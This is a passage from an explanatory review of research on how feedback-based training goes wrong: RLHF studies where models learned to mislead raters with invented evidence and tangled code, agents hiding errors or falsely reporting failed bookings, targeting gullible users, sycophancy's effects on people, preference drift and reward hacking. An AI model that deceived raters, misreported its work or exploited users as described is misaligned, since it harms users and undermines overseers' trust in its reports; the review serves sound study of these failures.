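| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per task, so chance could move each percentage by roughly 10 points. The increases of about 24 points on question answering and 18 on programming are still large. In the second row, raters ended up doing worse than random guessing.

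Raters used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540), so they had not become careless. A few gullible people do not explain the result either, because the error rate rose for at least 71% of raters in each setting.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted something irrelevant. After training, they were consistent and cited invented evidence that looked relevant. In one case, made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing persuaded a rater that a wrong answer was right. Incorrect programs also became more tangled, so raters could not follow the logic and had to rely on their own few tests. One such program passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. The program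 the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with rewards only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, raters' approval rose slightly or fell, and their acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed reward. On question answering, raters often said they were unsure, because the model had not been rewarded for explaining its answers well. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

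The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had sabotaged, but this one did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Other researchers widely cited the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the experiment, and reports serious problems in the question-answering code that the original paper did not mention. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether an argument was true. The policy received only the opening of each passage,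 and GPT-4o judged that at least 86% of these extracts contained too little information to answer the question.

Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing even though it can hardly learn to be correct. If correctness isn't rewarded, right and wrong answers score the same, and a small bonus for sounding convincing decides which one the policy gives. Xu offers the results from Wen and colleagues as an example of such a switch. The re-run models also chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions, an odd symptom of learning without information.

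Chandna and colleagues then repaired the Arena-votes version. They gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage and asked the policy to reason before answering. To fit the longer inputs, they needed a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

When the researchers cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, which had been the original sign of trouble. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the disappearance of the original pattern must be partly due to the newer model or the new prompts. They did not test those two changes separately because each run used eight expensive processors for about three days.

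A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they meant the reward to be flawed but did not intend or reward deception of people. They argue that raters in a hurry cannot check a long article either, and that developers with little computing power do cut their inputs short. The critics answer that the earlier studies behind this design gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

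The original paper said it studied standard practice, but the critics are right that it didn't, because a competent developer would try not to train a model on questions it cannot answer. However, the critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their model was more accurate, but more than a quarter of its answers were still wrong, and the re-run does not show whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

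The human results are still evidence about the models in the experiment. Raters who had the whole passage accepted invented evidence from a model that had seen only a fragment of it. The programming result is also less in doubt. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect. The experiment still shows that optimising against a reward that cannot detect errors can produce errors that people miss too. It does not show how often this happens when a developer gives the reward model the information it needs.

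*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. In its tests, training on feedback raised the share of answers given the top rating of 5 by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 10 percentage points and empty rhetoric by 6. Unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, each rose by about 4 points. These figures count misleading language, not readers who believed it.

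### Work that raters cannot see

The raters in the question-answering study had everything they needed except time. Raters of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or using other software, face a different problem because they may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that works in a user's terminal, a text interface for running commands. The rater judges the agent only from a log of each command's output.

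In the theory, training can go wrong in two ways. In "deceptive inflation", the agent leads the rater to overestimate how well it did, for instance by hiding error messages. In "overjustification", the agent does worse than it could have, just to keep the rater from underestimating its performance.

A small calculation shows how both can arise. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks, and every failure puts an error message in the log unless the agent suppresses it. Let k be the rater's estimate of how often a failing agent does so. When the log shows no error, the rater should put the chance of success at

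0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5k) = 1 / (1 + k)

If raters trust the agent and set k at 0.1, the probability is 91%. If approval equals this probability, hiding a failure raises approval from 0 to 91%. Suspicious raters, who set k at 1, still give 50%, so suspicion weakens the incentive to hide failures but does not remove it.

Suppose the agent can also produce a detailed log that proves it succeeded, but raters find the log tedious and take off 20 points. Trusting raters give a quiet success 91% and a detailed one 80%, so the agent learns to stay quiet. Suspicious raters give a quiet success only 50%, so the agent learns to produce the tedious logs. Neither kind of rater gets the best behaviour, which would be to report failures openly and successes briefly.

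Collecting more ratings of the same logs would not help, because every rater lacks the same information. The analysis shows the incentive, but not how strongly it affects commercial agents.

### Training on simulated approval

In one of the four experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a model learned to exploit hidden work of this kind. The researchers tested what would happen if a developer repeatedly trained an assistant on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In every round, the latest model held new conversations, the users reacted, and the researchers trained the model on those reactions using KTO, the method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

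The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had already gone through safety training and almost always behaved well. Other AI models played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, divided among four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval from simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
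| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To report a success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | A good short-term experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, users could not see that the software had returned an error. After training, some of the model's answers stated that the booking had gone through, while others included more requests for travel details, as if nothing had happened.

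Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. KTO has no special way of searching for new strategies, so training had to build on small differences between the model's ordinary answers. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, so a developer who checked it for signs of bad intent would have found few. They call such reasoning "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

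### Exploiting two users in a hundred

Most people would not rate an assistant highly for encouraging them to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Only some approved of harmful encouragement, and their opening descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest seemed independent and preferred sensible advice.

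Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It learned this just as well when the two groups' descriptions differed in other ways and no one was described as gullible.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why a small minority is enough. It reweights answers separately for each prompt x, which includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves, and it doesn't depend on the share of users who send such prompts. The disapproval of 98% of users would outweigh the approval of 2% if the model had to treat everybody alike, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can give each group the answers that group prefers. A smaller group only gives training fewer examples to learn from.

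Models have less opportunity to manipulate paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The exception is a set-up like the one Bai and colleagues used, in which the raters write the conversations and may reveal something about themselves.

Targeted behaviour is also hard to find. If one conversation in 50 resembles the therapy setting and 2% of those users are exploitable, harmful replies appear in one conversation in 2,500. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain none of them about 67% of the time. When 2% of users were exploitable in the experiment, the trained model scored no differently from the model it started from on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

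### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in safety data from two public datasets, one of them Anthropic's. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour hardly declined even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But the model's scores on the public benchmarks improved, so a developer who relied on them might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

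The second was to have GPT-4o mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a simple instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but led it to question whether the user should travel at all, for example because of the weather. A user who drops the plan may never learn that the tool failed, whereas one who gets a false confirmation finds out when they have no ticket.

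Part of the explanation is that a filter removes only what the judge recognises, and the judge often missed the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised harm well and removed a large share of the conversations. The model still became plainly harmful after training only on the borderline cases that the judge had passed. It apparently generalised from those cases to behaviour more harmful than any single example.

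### How much simulated users can show

The obvious objection is that the approval came from simulated users, not real people. The researchers chose settings where they expected bad behavior and designed users who would reward it. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic because every user who takes the risk has a good experience.

Williams and colleagues answer that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users react this way, since 2% was enough. People may approve because they enjoy validation, the harm comes later, they cannot see what the assistant did, or they want to corrupt it. Repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would also be expensive and, in a setting like therapy, probably unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues for evidence with real people.

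The first part of this answer is good, because a developer with millions of users cannot assume that none of them will reward harmful encouragement. But the simulated 2% reacted consistently and often, whereas real reactions are noisy and, like the hearts on Meta AI, rare. The appeal to Wen and colleagues is also weaker now, because Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers on the simulated-user study, later helped to write the critique of the Wen experiment. The simulations are best read as showing what repeated optimisation does once exploitable approval exists. They do not show how common such approval is.

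### What Claude's users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's value judgements in place of their own, or hand over personal decisions. The researchers call this risk "disempowerment potential" because they usually could not see whether any harm followed. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential in each conversation from none to severe, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

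A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, or about one in 1,300. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, as when the assistant confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

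To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers graded more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average, as did conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief.

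The share was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted, or judged something, against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The method partly explains this drop, because the researchers often identified such cases by the regret that users expressed, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. Users who have come to believe something false usually don't realize it.

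These correlations are consistent with the claim that users reward misleading validation, but they do not prove that the validation caused the approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody saw how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The pattern held across different subjects, so topic alone does not explain it, but differences between raters could. People who want validation may give a thumbs-up more readily.

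The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within high-risk subjects, so a shift in topics cannot explain the whole increase. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase built up over months, which does not fit a sudden effect of new models alone.

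A change in who leaves ratings could produce the same trend. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations carry a risk, and many of the other 95 are complaints about simple failures. If better models reduce those 95 to 60, the risky share rises from 5% to 7.7%, even though there are still only 5 risky conversations. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

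### From users' approval to a reward model

User approval affects a model's behaviour only if it influences the training reward. The same study therefore tested a reward model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply, such as a verdict on a moral question that the user should settle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 32 answers to each, and the researchers used best-of-N sampling to choose among them by the reward model's scores.

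As N grew, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell much. By the covariance rule for best-of-N, such answers therefore ranked about as high as the others on average. The reward model did not show the preference for them seen in the thumbs data, but it did not penalise them either. An average can hide opposite effects on different prompts, and the researchers say that the reward model sometimes scored the disempowering answer higher. Their grader was also noisy, occasionally giving different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference.

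A reward model that is neutral toward flattery offers little protection if a developer adds another signal that rewards it. In the earlier example, where a thumbs signal had 10% of the weight, flattery became rarer only because the main reward scored it lower. With a neutral main reward, the same signal would raise flattery from 50% to 62% of answers.

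## Preferences that change, and models that change them

Logs of user feedback show when approval changed but not why. For example, there were several possible explanations for the year-long rise in risky conversations among those that Claude's users rated. Four causes can look much the same in such a log, and detecting each one requires different data.

| Cause | What changes | Data that would reveal it |
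|---|---|---|
| Rater turnover | Different people supply the ratings | A record of who gave each rating and when they joined |
| Changing standards | The same people become stricter or start to value other qualities | Repeated ratings of an unchanged answer by the same person |
| Reward-model staleness | The policy gives answers unlike those the reward model learned from | New human ratings of the latest answers, to compare with the reward model's scores |
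| Influence by the model | Using the system changes what people approve of | A trial that gives the system to a random half of a group, then has everyone rate the same answers |

Turnover among raters can shift the average approval rate even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose lenient raters approve of 80% of answers and strict raters approve of 60%. If the strict share of the pool grows from half to three-quarters, approval drops from 70% to 65%. Staleness involves no change of taste, so it is not preference drift, but a developer who sees reward scores and approval diverge could mistake it for drift.

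The most useful tool for separating these causes is an anchor, an unchanged item that people rate again. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes anchors for AI judges, which a supplier can update without notice. If a judge's scores on a fixed set of human-labelled items change, the judge itself must have changed.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows how, without an anchor, drift in people's ratings can look like progress. Researchers fitted an AI evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas, then collected a second wave of ratings. People's ratings of an unchanged, human-written control idea rose by 0.44 points. The new AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, so the apparent gain was smaller than the drift.

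### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Some AI models on public comparison sites can serve as fixed reference points, because their developers never alter a released version. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters did not know which models they were judging, and they could reject both answers as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

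The later voters arrived, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points a month, so turnover contributed to the rise. But individual voters also became harsher. When the same voter judged the same pair over time, the share of "both are bad" votes increased by 2.30 points a month. Arena's data identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. The rise persisted on easy English prompts and with controls for difficulty, so it probably wasn't just harder prompts making old models look worse. However, the researchers had no prompt text and could have missed subtler changes in the prompts.

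Chen and colleagues suggest that better models raise people's expectations of all models. If so, the effect is gradual, because voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. It would also explain why the overall share of "both are bad" votes did not fall as models improved. That share was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, even though Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023.

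Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Suppose a user gives an answer a thumbs-up with probability σ(r − c), where r is its reward and c is the user's standard. If r is 1 and c rises from 0 to 1, approval falls from 73% to 50%. In a comparison, c applies to both answers and cancels:

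P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A) − c] − [r(B) − c]) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Rising standards are therefore a bigger problem for training on thumbs or hearts than for training on comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for training agents on live human scores, addresses the problem by turning scores into comparisons. It compares scores only within windows of ten scores, or about five seconds, on the assumption that a person's standard barely changes in that time.

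People's comparisons can also drift if they start to value different qualities. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, which could be momentary inconsistency. But the researchers also fitted a model of each person's choices in each session, and these models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Differences caused by random mistakes would not grow with the time between sessions, so this pattern suggests real change.

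### Discounting old comparisons

If tastes have changed, a model that learns equally from old and new comparisons will learn a mixture of old and new tastes. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO) to give recent comparisons more weight. They call the method non-stationary DPO.

The developer first records the period t in which a rater made each comparison. The reward in the Bradley-Terry formula then depends on time as well as on the prompt and the answer, and the developer aims to learn the reward for the present period, T. Ordinary DPO gives each comparison a penalty of −log σ(h), where h is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. It calculates each reward from the answer's probabilities under the trained and base policies.

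The new method multiplies that penalty by a discount:

total penalty = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · [−log σ(h)]

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest recorded period, T − 1, get full weight, and the weight is multiplied by γ for each period further back. At γ = 0.95, a comparison 20 periods older than the latest has a weight of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

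Suppose raters preferred answer A to answer B 70% of the time for 20 periods, then only 40% of the time for the next 20. With equal weights, A's win rate is 55%, so the model learns the outdated preference. With γ = 0.95, the recent half gets about 74% of the weight, so A's win rate falls to 48% and B gets the higher reward.

Discounting leaves less data to average over, so random errors matter more. The table below shows the trade-off for 100 periods with equal numbers of comparisons. It uses the effective sample size, which measures how much information a weighted pool contains.

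| Discount factor γ | Average age of the evidence, in periods | Effective number of periods | Random error, relative to no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 3.3 |

Son and colleagues divide the error in the same way, into a "learning" term for limited data and a "tracking" term for drift. For a simplified class of policies with d features, they set

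γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is an upper limit on the total drift. With 8 features and 100 periods, a B of 2 gives γ = 0.95, and a B of 8 gives 0.90. Their guarantee also shows what drift costs. The bound on lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Without drift, standard methods need only four times as much.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B with three kinds of simulated drift. In one test, the preferred answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from typical US answers to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The new method predicted the latest preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. When the switch was recent and affected most comparisons, the new method's lead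 reached about 20 percentage points. The two methods did equally well without drift. Simply adding the date to each prompt did not help much.

These results show that discounting works when preferences really have changed and the newest ones are the right target. In one of the tests, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. They also did not test the method on drift in real people's ratings. If ratings changed because of rater turnover, discounting would favour whoever joined most recently. If people had grown fonder of flattery, the model would pick up flattery faster.

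Applying the same discount to everyone is also wasteful if only some people's tastes have changed. *PEARL* (2026) studies selective forgetting for this situation. In a simulation, the tastes of 75% of users reversed over three rounds and then stayed fixed. By the tenth round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than a greedy alternative's.

### When the reward model is out of date

A reward model can also go stale while raters' tastes stay the same, because the policy moves towards answers outside the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues retrained weekly to deal with this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested ways of retraining over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the raters. In each round, the larger model labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained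 a much smaller reward model on the labels. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the smaller one.

Fresh comparisons greatly reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the base policy each round still had positive scores at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

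Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, partly because the pool had grown to four times its original size by the last round. When the researchers held the amount of data constant, mixing old and new comparisons was only slightly better than using the newest alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data, although the difference was smaller with larger reward models.

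Restarting each round of training from the base policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, damage from overoptimisation carried over, and average true scores stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds even with an updated reward model. A developer who notices overoptimisation late may therefore need to go back to an earlier model as well as collect new ratings.

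The advice to keep old comparisons and the advice to discount them apply to different situations. Wolf and colleagues used simulated raters whose tastes never changed, so the old comparisons were still correct and covered different answers from the new ones. If tastes do change, some old comparisons become wrong. Before deciding whether to keep old data, a developer should ask current raters to judge a sample of the old pairs again. If they mostly agree with the original choices, allowing for raters' usual inconsistency, the old data are worth keeping.

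### Rewards that an AI system can change

Neither pooling nor discounting helps if the AI system is changing what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this case. Normally, a system's actions change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the results. Their version adds a variable θ for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

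Suppose an assistant that serves a user's present taste earns a rating of 6 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 60. It could instead give answers in the first two rounds that the user rates only 3 each but that gradually shift the user's taste. The user then rates the next eight rounds 9 each, for a total of 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78. By the user's original taste, those eight rounds deserve only 2 each, and the total is 2 × 3 + 8 × 2 = 22. A system trained to maximise ratings as they come in would change the user's taste, even though the result is much worse by the original one.

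The incentive to shift a person's taste depends on the optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead training counts rewards. Over n rounds, serving the present taste yields a total reward of 6n and shifting it yields 9n − 12, so shifting yields more only if n is greater than 4. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for systems that maximise ratings as they come in. If a person's altered taste allows a higher long-run average rating than the original taste does, a long enough horizon will always create an incentive to alter it.

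Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets a high rating now and damages trust later. Optimizing only one step ahead ignores that damage, which a longer horizon would include. A short horizon also limits what a system can learn to do, since changing someone's mind may take many conversations.

Updating the reward model does not solve the problem, because people whose tastes have changed may sincerely approve of the change. In another of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially never wants to see conspiracy content, but once he has seen it, he always wants to see it. If asked for new ratings, Bob would then approve of what the system is doing.

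### Which self should count

To judge whether the system served Bob well, a developer has to decide which of his preferences matter. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find faults in all of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's taste at each moment | Rewards a system for making people easier to please |
| The taste the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation pays if the person is satisfied afterwards |
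| The taste the person starts with | Can hold people to views they would otherwise outgrow |
| The tastes the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people to develop further than they would alone |
| The taste at each moment, provided the AI leaves people's tastes as they would otherwise be | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The present taste, looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
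| One taste that the designer considers correct | Requires somebody to decide which taste is correct |
| Every taste the person could come to have, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | May rule out everything except inaction |

They place ordinary RLHF closest to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. (Ratings given after the consequences are known would still come from a person the system may have changed.)

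Relying on the original taste can also go badly, even though it seems the safest choice in the ten-round example. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

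Ratings alone cannot show whether a change is good. Suppose the two rounds rated 3 were dull first violin lessons, and the eight rounds rated 9 were the pleasure of playing. Judging by their original taste, the student might still rate that playing at 2, but few people would call the lessons manipulation. This case differs from Bob's in how the change came about, including whether the person knew what was happening and could refuse, which a record of ratings doesn't include.

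Later preferences are not always better considered than earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants took fewer features of the patients into account as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired. The researchers argue that AI systems should follow changes caused by reflection and ignore those caused by fatigue, but that the two cannot be told apart from choices alone.

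Carroll and colleagues do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of which wishes count. No formula works in every case, so the practical aim may be to find compromises that people accept.

### What flattering advice does to people

The concern about influence depends on whether AI systems change people in practice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight turns with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

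Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people the advice came from a human significantly changed these judgements.

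Participants in early tests often read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments had no neutral condition. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limitations. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI model, or to no model. Those with a model had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about choices that might be unwise.

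People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-life social contact was also slightly lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Satisfaction was only an exploratory measure, so that result needs to be replicated.

Several expected harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral model, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on intellectual humility, time spent with other people, how well participants felt others understood them, or emotional well-being. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came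 with poor reasons.

Over the trial's three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, although the models did not change and kept no memory of earlier conversations. The increase was steeper with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, sycophancy would receive a higher reward in the third week than in the first. Ratings of helpfulness did not rise in the same way, so the trial does not show that people's overall approval drifts towards flattery.

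### From people to AI and back

A feedback loop requires a model to learn from people and then change the people it learns from. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one full loop with a simple visual task. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

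An image classifier trained on those judgements chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The researchers traced the increase to noise in the labels. When they trained the classifier on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias exactly. With random labels and the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because the bias was the only pattern it could learn.

New participants then gave their own judgement of each group before seeing the classifier's. Before they worked with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. The bias did not grow when people learned from other people's judgements instead. It grew, but by less, when the researchers told participants that the AI's judgements came from a person. Working with an accurate AI system improved people's judgements.

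The experiment is strong evidence that a small human bias can grow as it passes from people to an AI system and back to people. However, judging faces at a glance is very different from evaluating an assistant's advice, and the classifier learned to copy labels rather than win approval. The researchers also did not train another classifier on the final group's judgements, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

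### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that repeated feedback between users and an AI system could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines their own noisy observations with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines all the users' estimates. The AI weights each user's confidence by λ₁, and each user weights the AI's confidence by λ₂.

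Users treat the AI as an independent source although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence twice and report greater confidence, which the AI passes back to everyone. Each cycle multiplies this recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is more than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new observations add only a fixed amount, so early errors become permanent. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in.

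The threshold is less alarming if the AI averages its users' views. If it gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product equals λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities not learned by imitating people could move a population away from lock-in.

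They then simulated the process with 100 AI agents in place of people. The agents held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another AI model that summarised the agents' own views. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and real people also talk to each other and encounter new evidence.

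They looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations on a site that offered access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

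These mixed results only weakly support the hypothesis. Users may have brought different tasks to the new versions, and a narrower range of ideas does not show that users hold false beliefs or that their preferences have changed. Qiu and colleagues say AI companies are best placed to run a better test, because they can randomise which users get which model. If a company also had both groups rate the same answers before and after using their assigned model, it could measure how much the new model had changed what people approve of.

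## Corrections to the feedback and the training

A developer whose model flatters users or hides its mistakes can change the feedback, the score that training derives from it, or how strongly training optimizes for that score. Reweighting the pool of raters, taking medians and discounting old ratings change how ratings are combined, but none helps when most raters make the same mistake. Other corrections are meant to limit the damage from a flawed score or give raters better information.

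### Limits on optimisation

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the base policy, where the reward model is usually most accurate. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without it. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the answers. In another, a small AI judge that had the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was actually right.

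| Training | Reward from a program | Reward from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

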